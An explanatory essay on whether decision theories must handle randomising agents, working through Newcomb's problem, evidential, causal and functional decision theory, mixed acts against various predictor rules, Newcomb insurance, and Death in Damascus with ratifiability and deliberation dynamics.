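# Must a decision theory handle agents that can randomise?

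## Newcomb's problem, decision theories and chance devices

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, human or artificial, should choose when it is unsure of the outcome. The usual rule is to maximise expected utility. The agent rates the outcome of each option in each state the world might be in, weights those ratings by the probability of each state, and takes the option with the highest total. This rule is mostly uncontroversial, but problems arise when someone has forecast the choice and arranged the outcomes to suit the forecast before the agent acts. Philosophers call such a forecaster a predictor, and they have disagreed since 1969 about how an agent should choose when facing one. A smaller literature covers agents that can let a coin toss or a quantum device decide for them. If an agent does this, a predictor could know it thoroughly and still not know what it is about to do.

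The disagreement arises from Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published. An agent faces two boxes. The transparent one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with a very good record has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. Nothing the agent does now can change the contents, and the agent knows all of this.

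| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, two-boxing pays $1,000 more. Yet one-boxers nearly always leave with $1 million, and two-boxers with $1,000. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) calls a decision problem Newcomb-like when an action is evidence about the world beyond its own effects. Such a problem needs no predictor. In the medical version, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a hidden condition produces both an illness and a habit, so the habit is a sign of the illness but doesn't contribute to it.

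### Two formulas, two verdicts

Evidential decision theory (EDT) rates an option by the value the agent should expect given that it chooses that option:

V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · u(a, s)

Here a is an option, s a state of the world, u(a, s) the utility of the outcome, and P(s | a) the probability of the state conditional on the choice. Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make, and that utility goes with money. Then:

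V(one-box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

V(two-box) = 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

An EDT agent one-boxes, and would do so even if the predictor were much less accurate. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, puts the threshold at an accuracy of 50.05%.

Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what an option brings about. In the version that the philosopher David Lewis gave in 1981, the states are complete hypotheses about how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend on its acts, and each keeps the same probability whichever option the agent is considering:

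U(a) = Σₛ P(s) · u(a, s)

Let q be the agent's probability that the million is in the box. Then:

U(one-box) = q × 1,000,000

U(two-box) = q × 1,001,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000 = q × 1,000,000 + 1,000

The 99% figure no longer appears in either line. It may well influence q, but q is the same in both lines, so the expected payoff of two-boxing is exactly 1,000 higher whether the agent thinks the box is probably full or probably empty.

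One-boxers usually object that people who follow CDT predictably end up with less money, which shouldn't happen if CDT is the theory of rational choice. Causal theorists usually reply that the problem happens to reward irrational people, and that EDT amounts to arranging for good news instead of good results. CDT is more popular than EDT among those who distinguish them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but there is no consensus. Neal defends two-boxing in every version that someone could stage with present technology, and one-boxing only where the predictor simulates the agent's thoughts, because the agent may then be the simulation.

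A third family, the policy-level theories, treats the choice as one about the procedure that produces an act rather than about the act itself. The best known is functional decision theory (FDT), described in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017). An FDT agent assumes that its decision procedure may also be running elsewhere, for instance in the head of someone predicting it, and looks for the output with the best results across all those places. The formula resembles CDT's, except that the agent imagines changing the procedure's output and everything that depends on it, including forecasts that the agent did not cause. In Newcomb's problem this gives the same figures as EDT, and the agent one-boxes. It does so only if the forecast really depends on the procedure's output. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) describes a predictor who goes by eye colour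 alone, knowing that 99% of blue-eyed people two-box. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this takes both boxes, since the forecast does not depend on its reasoning. Updateless decision theory, a close relative, has the agent pick a whole policy without first conditioning on what it has observed. MacDermott and colleagues read FDT as including this feature, which makes a difference when both boxes are transparent. EDT and CDT agents who see the million take both boxes, while an FDT agent takes one, as it would have wanted to commit itself to doing. FDT's weakness, which both papers concede, is that nobody has a full theory of what would be the case if a given procedure returned a different output.

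### Pure and mixed acts

So far the agent has chosen one of two options outright, which is called a pure act. In a mixed act, the agent lets a chance device pick among the options with fixed probabilities, for example by one-boxing if a fair coin lands heads and two-boxing if it lands tails. The agent must abide by the device's result, so an agent that is merely undecided, and gives itself even odds of choosing either option, is not performing a mixed act.

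Game theorists call randomised choices mixed strategies, and could hardly do without them. When a footballer takes a penalty, the only stable arrangement is for the kicker and goalkeeper each to go left or right at random with equal probability, because either could exploit the other's bias toward one side. Randomising has been less well received in the theory of individual choice. In *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, Zollman (2020) calls that status "thorny" and finds it hard to justify choosing at random without accepting some awkward consequences. The economist Robert Aumann doubted that serious people would settle an important decision by tossing a coin.

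The doubt has a short proof behind it, which Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, sets out. Hold the probabilities of the states fixed. Let δ be a mixed act that picks option a with probability δ(a). Its expected utility is

EU(δ) = Σₛ P(s) Σₐ δ(a) · u(a, s) = Σₐ δ(a) · EU(a)

The second step only changes the order of addition. The result is a weighted average of the values of the pure acts, and an average is never larger than the largest number in it. A mixed act can therefore at most tie with the best pure act, and only when every pure act with a positive chance of being chosen is among the best.

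Icard borrows an example from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith in which a driver comes to a stop sign on an empty road. There is a one-in-ten chance that an officer is watching. The driver would lose 20 units of utility from a ticket and 1.1 in time and wear from stopping. Driving through has an expected loss of 2, so the driver should stop. Tossing a coin to decide has an expected loss of 1.55, halfway between the two. The same is true in Newcomb's problem as long as q stays fixed. With q at one half, one-boxing is worth 500,000, two-boxing 501,000 and tossing a fair coin 500,500. A causal decision theorist who tosses the coin therefore gives up an expected 500 compared with two-boxing.

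Early versions of CDT had some difficulty even stating this. They relied on conditionals of the form "if I were to do this, that would happen", and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, there may be no fact about how an untossed coin would have landed. Brian Skyrms avoided the difficulty by separating the background that the agent cannot influence from the things it can, and averaging over the latter within each possible background. For a coin toss, the inner sum in the formula above averages over what the coin might do, and the outer sum averages over what the predictor may already have done.

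### Where the averaging argument stops

The proof assumes that P(s) is the same for every δ. Icard explicitly requires that the state that fixes the agent's utility not depend on how the agent came to select its act. He gives an example where it does depend on this, in which someone plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who will learn the player's strategy, including any odds the player has set, before moving. Count a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. Each pure act is then worth −1, because the opponent plays whatever beats it. An even mixture of the three is worth 0, because knowing that all three are equally likely gives the opponent no advantage. The mixture is therefore worth more than any of the acts in it, which the proof had seemed to rule out.

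A predictor can bring about the same pattern without waiting for the agent to commit itself. If the forecast responds to the agent's way of choosing, the probability that belongs in the sum is P(s | δ), and the value of a mixed act becomes

V(δ) = Σₛ P(s | δ) Σₐ δ(a) · u(a, s)

The first factor now depends on δ, so the expression no longer reduces to a weighted average. The forecast may depend on *whether* the agent mixes at all. For example, Nozick stipulated in a note to his original paper that the opaque box stays empty if the predictor foresees that someone will randomise. The forecast may also depend on *how* the agent mixes. A predictor who works out the odds and predicts the more likely option will predict one-boxing if its chance is 51%, but two-boxing if that chance is 49%.

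A pure act can still be best when the averaging rule fails. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) contains a version of Newcomb's problem in which an agent that takes the first option with probability p can expect a reward of 1/4 + p/2 + p(1 − p)/4. Always taking the first option yields 0.75 and never taking it yields 0.25. Deciding by a fair coin yields an expected 0.5625, which is more than the average of the two, 0.5, so the averaging rule fails. But the expected reward keeps rising until p = 1, so the agent does best by always taking the first option.

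The decision theories differ here too. Neither tossing a coin nor taking one box causes the forecast, so a CDT agent uses the same P(s) for every act, pure or mixed. The averaging result therefore holds for it, as it does at the stop sign. EDT and the policy-level theories let P(s) vary with the act, so they can disagree with CDT about whether a coin is worth buying.

Randomising also complicates EDT's use of the predictor's accuracy. Neal imagines a population in which everybody randomises, half of them one-boxing with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor who can tell the two groups apart, and who forecasts the likelier choice for each, will be right 80% of the time, both among those who end up with one box and among those who end up with two. But someone who has just decided to one-box with probability 0.8 can infer that the predictor forecast one-boxing,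 so the forecast is certainly right if the device picks one box and certainly wrong if it picks two. The overall chance of a correct forecast is still 80%, but an EDT agent who used that figure as the probability of a correct forecast given each choice would get the wrong answer.

### Unpredictable to whom?

Whether a chance device makes any difference depends on how well the predictor can foresee its output. Physical randomness comes from a process, such as a quantum measurement, whose outcomes the predictor cannot forecast any better than the odds allow. Pseudo-random numbers look patternless, but a program computes them from a starting value, the seed, so anyone who has both the program and the seed can reproduce them. Most random numbers used in software are pseudo-random.

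Levinstein and Soares use both sorts of coin. Their pseudo-random coin shows the agent no pattern beyond how often it lands heads, but the predictor knows how each toss will come out, so to the predictor a mixed act using this coin amounts to a pure act. Their other coin is truly indeterministic, so the predictor can foresee whether the agent will use it but can only guess how it will land. People can produce the first sort of randomness without equipment. Neal suggests one-boxing if the digits of your phone number add up to an even number. Few people know offhand whether they do, so the choice is effectively random to the person making it, but anyone with a phone book can work it out.

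Whether a number is unpredictable depends on who is predicting it, what they know and when, so its source alone doesn't settle the question. Quantum random digits printed last week give no protection against a predictor who has read them, while a simple pseudo-random generator may be enough against one who has neither the seed nor the computing power to recover it. Ordinary dice would defeat most human predictors, though a predictor who simulates the agent and its surroundings in full detail, which Neal counts as fantasy for now, might predict the dice too. Quantum devices could offer stronger protection. Aaronson's *Randomness Rules in Quantum Mechanics* describes protocols that stretch a short random seed into many more bits, whose randomness is guaranteed unless nature uses faster-than-light signals to bias them. Even then, the predictor may foresee that the agent will consult the device,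 and with what odds, and may have filled the boxes accordingly.

There is disagreement about how much of this a decision theory has to cover. *Cheating Omega*, a LessWrong post, proposes taking quantum coins to Newcomb's problem and argues that a theory unable to account for such devices is the wrong theory for the real world. Several commenters replied that this merely swaps the problem for a different one. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* argues, by contrast, that a theory should not assume a randomiser is available, because some agents will not have one. It remains an open question whether a theory meant for real agents must say what to do when a chance device is available, when there is none, and when the predictor has foreseen its use.

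## What randomising achieves against Newcomb's predictor

*Cheating Omega* describes a plan for using a quantum coin in Newcomb's problem. After the predictor makes its offer, the agent tosses the coin twice. The agent takes both boxes if both tosses land tails and otherwise takes only the opaque box, so the probability of two-boxing, p, is one in four. The predictor may know the plan and the odds, but it must decide whether to fill the opaque box before the coin lands. Since one-boxing is three times as likely as two-boxing, a predictor that wants to be right as often as possible predicts one-boxing and puts the million in.

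Three times in four the agent then leaves with $1,000,000, and the fourth time with $1,001,000. The average is $1,000,250, which is $250 more than one-boxing outright would bring. For a predictor that fills the box whenever one-boxing is the likelier choice, the expected payoff is

1,000,000 + 1,000p, if p is below 1/2

1,000p, if p is above 1/2

Below 1/2, each extra percentage point of p adds $10 to the expected payoff, so an agent with p = 0.49 expects $1,000,490. The expected payoff approaches $1,000,500 as p approaches 1/2, but at exactly 1/2 it depends on how the predictor breaks ties. If the predictor leaves the box empty in a tie, no value of p is best, because for any value below 1/2 there is a higher one, also below 1/2, that pays more. An agent that doubts the predictor's arithmetic should also keep p some way below 1/2. Going from p = 0.25 to p = 0.49 gains $240, which is not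 worth it if it adds more than a 0.024% risk of losing the million.

The plan also works against a predictor that makes mistakes. In the post's version, the predictor first works out which choice is more likely, then reverses a fixed share of its forecasts at random.

| Forecasts reversed | One-boxing | Two coins (p = 1/4) | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000,000 | $1,000,250 | $1,000 |
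| 1% | $990,000 | $990,250 | $11,000 |
| 49.9% | $501,000 | $501,250 | $500,000 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $500,250 | $501,000 |

The two-coin plan earns $250 more than one-boxing in every row, because the reversals lower both plans' payoffs by the same amount. In the last row the forecast doesn't depend on the agent, and two-boxing earns the most.

### Whether the problem is still Newcomb-like

*Cheating Omega* concludes from these figures that Newcomb's problem is "not Newcomblike" given quantum dice, but its argument contains an arithmetic error. Randomising with p just under 1/2 gains almost $500 over one-boxing, however good the predictor is. The post says that two-boxing against a predictor that merely guesses also gains $500, so the dice seem to make every predictor no better than a guesser. But two-boxing against a guesser has an expected payoff of $501,000 (half of $1,000,000 plus a certain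 $1,000), compared with $500,000 for one-boxing, so it gains $1,000 and the two gains don't match.

The conclusion would be doubtful even if the figures matched. An agent with p = 0.49 expects $1,000,490, and an agent with p = 0.51 expects $510. Nearly all the money still depends on which choice the predictor expects, and the agent's choice of odds is still evidence about what is in the box, which is what made the problem Newcomb-like in the first place. Randomising adds at most $500 to the expected payoff, or 0.05% of the large prize.

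The one thing randomising changes is that the evidence about the box now lies in the odds rather than the act. Someone who has set p at 1/4 and is sure the predictor foresaw it can count on the million however the coins land. This slightly lowers the accuracy above which it is worth seeking a forecast of one-boxing. If accuracy is measured by the share of forecasts that the predictor leaves unchanged, the threshold falls from 50.05% to 50.025% for an agent who mixes near one half.

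The post first presents its scenario using the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which both results of a quantum toss occur, each in its own branch of the universe. A predictor that knew the entire future would then foresee both branches but could prepare the box only once for both. The arithmetic works without this interpretation, as long as the predictor cannot foresee the toss. One commenter suggested that the predictor could get round this by entangling the box with the coins, so that the box holds the million unless both coins land tails. The two-coin plan would then be worth $750,250. The reply was that the box's contents would no longer be settled in advance, which leaves a simple trade that any decision theory can handle.

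### Predictors with other rules

The agent gets the extra $250 because the predictor rounds probabilities. It treats an agent who will probably take one box the same as one who certainly will, but it could treat them differently.

Under the rule in Nozick's 1969 note, the predictor leaves the box empty if it foresees that someone will randomise, which includes going by the colour of the next object they happen to see. Someone who randomises and two-boxes with probability p can then expect only $1,000p, or $250 for the two-coin plan, while one-boxing outright is worth $1,000,000. Neal calls this an unmotivated restriction. People randomise in games all the time, and he thinks a rule against it is about as odd as leaving the box empty for anyone whose reasoning involves logarithms. The rule does penalise a way of choosing rather than a choice, since someone who dithers would escape the penalty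 even if the predictor also gave them a 25% chance of two-boxing.

A commenter on *Cheating Omega* proposed a rule based on the odds alone, under which the predictor fills the box only for agents who are certain to take one box. Another pointed out that nobody would qualify, because anyone might die before choosing. The first commenter then settled for a chance of one-boxing above 99.95%. In general, if the predictor fills the box whenever the probability p of two-boxing is below a threshold t, randomising gains at most $1,000t on average, which is 50 cents when t is 0.05%.

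The predictor can also do without a threshold. Neal reports a rule from Scott Aaronson's 2013 book on which the predictor, having worked out the odds, fills the box with a probability equal to the chance of one-boxing. The agent's expected payoff becomes

(1 − p) × 1,000,000 + p × 1,000 = 1,000,000 − 999,000p

Each percentage point added to p now lowers the expected payoff by $9,990, so one-boxing outright is best. The two-coin plan has an expected payoff of $750,250, the same as with the entangled box, although here the contents are settled beforehand. A commenter had suggested shrinking the prize in proportion to p, which gives the same averages. Aaronson's lottery avoids the objection raised to that suggestion in the post, which was that the predictor may only fill the box or leave it empty.

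This rule also weakens the idea that quantum physics might make Newcomb's problem impossible. A reader of Aaronson's blog argued that an exact copy of a person would still choose differently because nature is random. Aaronson replied in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind* that a predictor who knew the brain's quantum state would only have to calculate probabilities. The problem would then arise as before.

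Forecasting by lottery makes the predictor less accurate. Against the two-coin plan, always forecasting one-boxing is right 75% of the time. Under the proportional rule, the forecast is right with probability (1 − p)² + p², which is 62.5% for this plan and no better than chance at p = 1/2. The post raises the question of whether a predictor that wants people to one-box should accept this loss of accuracy. People will stop believing in the predictor if its record is poor, and forecasting two-boxing for agents who will probably one-box damages that record. Later participants who see its accuracy fall cannot easily tell whether the predictor has got worse or earlier participants were tossing coins.

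### A general condition

All of these rules say how the forecast responds to the agent's odds. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, states the general case. Let x be the small prize, z the large one, and F(p) the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing when the agent two-boxes with probability p. The expected payoff is

E(p) = xp + z(1 − F(p))

and its slope is

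E′(p) = x − zF′(p)

A small increase in p adds x times that increase to the agent's expected winnings and subtracts z times the resulting increase in the forecast, F(p). The best plan therefore depends on whether the forecast's slope, F′(p), is above or below x/z, which is 0.001 with the usual prizes. If the slope is below 0.001 for every p, the agent does best by always two-boxing, and if it is above 0.001 for every p, by always one-boxing. Otherwise, Sjölander says, the best plan is the mixed one at which F′(p) = x/z.

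That last step needs a further condition, because a point where the payoff is flat may be a peak or a trough. It is a peak if F′ rises through x/z as p increases. Just below the point, the forecast then responds too weakly to cancel the gain from raising p, but just above it the response outweighs that gain. If F′ falls through x/z, the point is a trough, and the agent should move away from it in either direction. Even a peak may be lower than the payoff at p = 0 or p = 1, so those must be checked too.

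A predictor described by Neal supplies an example of both. It runs three simulations of the agent and goes with the majority. Every simulated agent uses the same odds as the real one but makes its own toss, so the chance of a two-boxing forecast is

F(p) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

with slope 6p(1 − p). This equals 0.001 at two places. One is p ≈ 0.00017, where the slope is rising, and the expected payoff is $1,000,000.08. The agent gains eight cents over one-boxing outright by two-boxing about once in 6,000 times. The other is p ≈ 0.99983, where the slope is falling. The payoff there is $999.92, eight cents *less* than two-boxing outright would bring.

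Neal admits that eight cents is a small gain, but its size depends on the number of simulations. With one simulation, F(p) = p, which is the proportional rule, and randomising gains nothing. With 101, the best p is about 0.30 and the gain is about $287. As the number grows, the majority almost always matches the likelier choice, so the predictor behaves more like the one in *Cheating Omega*. For that predictor, F jumps from 0 to 1 at p = 1/2 and is flat elsewhere. The slope of F never equals 0.001, so the equation has no solution even though randomising raises the expected payoff.

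| How the predictor fills the box | Payoff at p = 1/4 | Best p |
|---|---|---|
| If one-boxing is likelier | $1,000,250 | As close to 1/2 as possible from below |
| Never for a randomiser (Nozick) | $250 | 0 |
| With probability 1 − p | $750,250 | 0 |
| By majority of three simulations | $844,000 | About 0.00017 |

Sjölander's condition assumes that the predictor is equally likely to forecast two-boxing for any two agents with the same p. Under Nozick's rule, this assumption fails when one agent tosses a coin and the other is merely hard to predict.

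### How accurate a predictor can be

Newcomb's problem usually comes with a stipulated accuracy, such as 99%. Against a randomiser the predictor may be unable to achieve it. Suppose that it forecasts two-boxing with probability F, and that it has no information about how the agent's coin will land. The forecast is right if forecast and coin both point to two boxes or both to one, so the chance of a correct forecast is

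R = pF + (1 − p)(1 − F)

The predictor's accuracy is a weighted average of p and 1 − p, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. The predictor does best by always naming the more likely choice, which gives it an accuracy of max(p, 1 − p). That is 75% against the two-coin plan and barely over 50% against an agent who mixes almost evenly. More brain scans or computing power would not raise its accuracy, because nothing it can measure helps predict the toss.

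The predictor that reverses 1% of its forecasts is right about the agent with the two coins 0.99 × 0.75 + 0.01 × 0.25 = 74.5% of the time, not 99%. It can be right 99% of the time about a randomiser only if the randomiser's p is at most 1% or at least 99%, and a p of 1% adds no more than $10 to the payoff from one-boxing.

The 99% might instead be the predictor's accuracy across all participants. If it never errs about people who choose outright, up to 4% of participants could use the two-coin plan without bringing its overall accuracy below 99%. But those 4% could then infer very little about their own case from that figure. For this reason, Neal normally defines the problem so that nothing participants know about themselves changes the probability, given their choice, that the forecast is right. Randomisers who can infer the forecast from their own odds violate this requirement, so for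 them he considers a weaker one, that the forecast be right with probability R overall, before the result of the toss is known. He also mentions that a forecast could be counted as correct whenever it names the more likely choice. A predictor could then be 99% accurate about any randomiser who avoids even odds, but the figure would no longer measure how often the contents of the box match what the agent takes.

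Neal doubts that randomising matters much in the standard problem. Most arguments there favour taking either one box or both, and a participant who ends up indifferent can pick either option. Randomising matters more in a variant called Newcomb insurance, which the philosopher Arif Ahmed discussed in 2014.

### Newcomb insurance

In this variant the opaque box holds $100 or nothing, and the transparent box is empty. After choosing, but before the opaque box is opened, the participant must bet on whether the forecast was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75. Betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The totals are:

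| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Take both, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Take both, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

Both bets are fair if the predictor is 75% accurate, and the problem assumes that it is more accurate than that.

A CDT agent that picks a plan for both stages at once can discard two of the four plans. Whatever the forecast was, taking both boxes and betting "wrong" pays $50 more than taking one and betting "right", and taking one and betting "wrong" likewise beats taking both and betting "right". Both remaining plans involve betting "wrong", and which is better depends on the forecast. If the predictor probably forecast one box, the agent should take both. But as it leans towards taking both, it comes to think that the predictor probably forecast that, in which case it should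 take one. As it then leans towards taking one, it comes to think that the predictor probably forecast one box, so it should take both.

Neal imagines forbidding coins and giving the participant a button that switches a display between "1" and "2". The number showing at an unknown moment in the last ten minutes becomes the decision. The CDT agent keeps pressing the button, and its final choice depends on the exact timing of the presses, so in effect it randomises without having decided to. The pressing also keeps its probability for each forecast at about one half, since otherwise it would have a reason to settle on one number. But if F is one half in the accuracy formula, R is also one half whatever p is, and the problem requires R to be above three quarters. Neal concludes that nobody could stage the variant without simulating participants' thoughts in detail.

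Neal's argument depends on which participants count. Ahmed also considers a "sophisticated" CDT agent that foresees it will bet "right" at the second stage. This agent doesn't vacillate. It takes whichever number of boxes it already thought the predictor had forecast, and becomes more confident as it does so. Neal also accepts that a predictor might exceed 75% over the whole population. He claims that many careful participants would reason in the unstable way and couldn't sensibly believe the advertised accuracy in their own case. He is right to include them, since the variant was meant to test CDT, but the impossibility is narrower than it first sounds because it doesn't cover every participant.

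If the predictor simulates thoughts, the instability can be resolved. Participants cannot tell whether they are the simulation, so a CDT agent that is almost sure its counterpart will choose as it does can settle on taking one box and betting "right", for about $125. Neal also checks the mixed plans. When he puts $40 in the transparent box, one of them is stable, but its expected value is only $99.50, so here the agent does better not to randomise.

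### What the theories recommend

Suppose that the predictor has filled the boxes and the agent is choosing its odds. CDT holds the probability of the million, q, fixed, so that any p is worth

q × 1,000,000 + 1,000p

This is highest at p = 1 under every prediction rule considered so far. By CDT's standard the two-coin plan is $250 better than one-boxing and $750 worse than two-boxing. The exception is a predictor that works by simulation. With three simulations, the agent has a one-in-four chance of being the real participant and a three-in-four chance of being a simulation whose vote may decide the forecast. If it assumes that the others use the same odds, the difference between one-boxing and two-boxing is

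−(1/4) × 1,000 + (3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × 1,000,000

which is zero at p ≈ 0.00017. Neal finds that CDT and EDT agree on this figure, and that an agent who strayed from it slightly would want to return. He takes the result to refute the idea that real and simulated participants must all make the same choice.

Against the *Cheating Omega* predictor, EDT favours a p just under 1/2, so there may be no best act. Under Nozick's rule and the proportional rule, it favours p = 0. Policy-level theories give the same recommendations as long as the forecast depends on the odds the agent's procedure produces. Against a predictor that ignores those odds, such as the one who goes by eye colour, they recommend two-boxing outright.

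EDT and the policy-level theories can recommend different actions after the coins are tossed. Suppose the coins show heads, so the plan is to take one box. An EDT agent that is certain the predictor acted on a one-in-four chance of two-boxing is now certain that the million is there, so it prefers to take both boxes. But if it would actually do so, its chance of two-boxing was always higher than one in four, and a predictor that foresaw this will have left the box empty. A policy-level agent avoids this problem by treating obedience to the coins as part of what it chooses. An EDT agent may need to bind itself in advance, for instance by letting a machine read the coins and take the boxes.

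CDT and EDT disagree much less about what to do before the prediction. If a CDT agent can commit to some odds while the predictor is still gathering evidence, and the predictor will notice, the commitment causes the forecast, so CDT recommends the same odds as EDT. The plan in *Cheating Omega* relies on such a commitment, which the post compares to throwing the steering wheel out of the window in a game of chicken.

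Sjölander judges whole theories from this earlier standpoint by asking which one a policymaker should instil in a population. With the usual prizes, he finds that CDT does better than EDT only if instilling CDT instead of EDT raises the chance of a two-boxing forecast by less than 0.1 percentage points. If the predictor uses only traits that the training doesn't change, such as age, the training won't affect its forecast, and the policymaker should teach people to take both boxes.

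## Death in Damascus and the price of a coin

Newcomb's predictor rewards people for being predictable, so a coin adds little there. Other predictors use their forecasts against the agent, and being unpredictable can then help a great deal. The standard example comes from *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978), an early statement of CDT. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo overnight, and Death finds him there. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

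Gibbard and Harper turn this into a decision problem by supposing that the man knows how Death works. Death has an appointment book, and a person dies only if the book correctly names the city they will be in. The entry rests on a very reliable forecast, and Death can no longer change it. If survival is worth 10 and death 0, the payoffs are:

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
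| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Go to Aleppo | 10 | 0 |

Let q be the agent's probability that Death will be in Damascus. By CDT's formula,

U(Damascus) = 10(1 − q)

U(Aleppo) = 10q

In Newcomb's problem a CDT agent didn't need a value for q, because two-boxing came out ahead for any value. Here it does need one, and its best evidence is its own intention. If it is sure that it will stay, q is close to 1, so leaving looks worth almost 10 and staying almost nothing. If it changes its mind, q falls towards 0 and staying looks better. The agent therefore has reason to prefer the other city as soon as it settles on one.

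### Ratifiable acts

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed that people should choose the act that will still look best to them once they have chosen it, and he called such an act ratifiable. Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, gives the idea a causal form. Write U_A(B) for the causal expected utility of act B, worked out with the probabilities that the agent would have if it were sure of doing A:

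U_A(B) = Σₛ P(s | A) · u(B, s)

Act A is ratifiable if U_A(A) is at least as large as U_A(B) for every available B. The agent first updates its view of the predictor on the assumption that it does A, then holds that view fixed while comparing A with the alternatives. Two-boxing is ratifiable in Newcomb's problem, because someone sure of taking both boxes expects the opaque one to be empty and prefers $1,000 to nothing. One-boxing is not ratifiable, because someone sure of it expects the million to be there and would gain $1,000 by taking both. In Damascus neither pure act is ratifiable, because an agent sure of going to either city values going there at about 0 and going to the other at about 10.

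EDT avoids this difficulty. Under EDT, both cities have a value of about 0, so any small advantage, such as the chance to visit one's mother in Damascus, breaks the tie. Under CDT the visit doesn't help, because once the agent has decided to stay in Damascus, leaving still looks better. Harper reports that the philosopher Reed Richter took this to show that EDT is clearly the better theory.

Harper replies that the agent can also choose mixed acts, which leave the choice of city to a chance device, whether a coin or something in the agent's head. He assumes that Death can foresee the odds but not the outcome. If the agent stays in Damascus with a probability x above one half, it should expect Death there, so it survives with probability 1 − x. If x is below one half, it should expect Death in Aleppo, so it survives with probability x. Mixing evenly gives it an even chance of surviving wherever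 Death goes, which is worth 5, the most it can secure.

The even mixture is also ratifiable. An agent sure of mixing evenly has no reason to expect Death in one city more than in the other. With q at one half, both cities and all mixtures of them are worth 5, so no option is better than the even mixture. Harper is using the Nash equilibrium from game theory, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. Many games, including the penalty kick, have no equilibrium unless the players can randomise. Game theorists don't treat this as a reason to give up on equilibria, and Harper thinks a similar need for randomising is no reason to give up on ratifiability. His full rule is to discard the unratifiable acts and choose the remaining act with the highest causal expected utility. If no act is ratifiable, he calls the case pathological and is content for CDT to give no advice.

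Richter had another example, in which two partners choose separately between two options. Each gets 10 if both pick the first option and 100 if their choices differ, and each loses 1,000 if both pick the second. Each expects the other to make the same choice, so the first option seems sensible. It isn't ratifiable, because someone sure that their partner will pick the first option would rather pick the second. But if each partner picks the first option with probability 0.924, using separate randomising devices, each can expect about 16.8. That is more than the 10 each would get if both simply picked the first option, so an EDT agent would prefer this mixture too.

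In Damascus, by contrast, a CDT agent has only a weak reason to mix, because the averaging result shows that the mixture can at most tie with the best pure act. Arbital's *Death in Damascus*, an entry in an online reference work, points out that CDT therefore needs an extra rule to select the even mixture when every policy looks equally good. Harper's requirement of ratifiability is such a rule, since going straight to Aleppo stops looking good once the agent is sure it will go there.

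### Deliberating until nothing changes

Skyrms modelled how an agent might arrive at the even mixture without looking for it. The agent starts with a probability for each of its own acts and works out their causal expected utilities. It becomes somewhat more inclined towards any act that looks better than its present state of indecision, revises its view of where Death is, and starts again. In the version that Harper reports, the amount by which act a beats indecision is

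C(a) = max(0, U(a) − Σ_b P(b) · U(b))

and the agent's new probability for a is

P′(a) = (k · P(a) + C(a)) / (k + Σ_b C(b))

where the sums run over all the acts and k measures the agent's caution. Suppose that k is 10 and the agent gives itself a 0.6 chance of staying. It takes q to be 0.6 as well, so staying looks worth 4, leaving 6 and indecision 4.8. Leaving beats indecision by 1.2, and the chance of staying falls to 0.536. On the next round it falls to 0.516, and it goes on towards one half, where neither city looks better than remaining undecided. A hastier agent may never get there. With k at 1, the chance of staying drops from 0.6 to 0.27, then jumps to 0.83, and continues to swing.

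Harper says that someone who reaches the resting point has "reasoned himself into becoming a chance device". Such a person would be equally likely to go either way if forced to act, and would not need a coin.

Harper claims that the resting point remains at one half when staying carries a small bonus, but this doesn't follow from the model. If the bonus is worth 0.5, the cities look equally good when 10(1 − q) + 0.5 = 10q, so q, and with it the chance of staying, is 0.525. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares value life at $1,000 and charge $1 for fleeing, and they find a resting point of 0.5005. Even odds still give an agent the highest guaranteed payoff against a Death who foresees its odds, but deliberation doesn't always lead to the mixture that game theory recommends.

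Causal theorists also disagree about what an agent should do once its deliberation has reached equilibrium. Harper holds that only the mixed act is rational. Frank Arntzenius, who objects to decisions that people can foresee regretting, thinks decision theory determines what agents should believe about their acts but not which acts are rational. James Joyce permits either city, or any mixture of the two.

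### When the predictor foresees the act itself

The argument so far relies on Harper's assumption that Death foresees only the odds. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, shows that the value of a mixed act can collapse if the predictor also foresees where the agent will end up. In his first example, an animal shelter tosses a coin and sends you two brothers, Tom and Tim, who are either both cats or both dogs. A $100 bet that Tim is a cat would be fair, and so would one that he is a dog. But a friend proposes that you must bet that Tim is a dog if Tom is a cat, and that Tim is a cat if Tom is a dog. You would be certain to lose. Averaging the values of the two fair bets gives the wrong answer, because Tom's species decides which bet you make and also shows which bet will lose.

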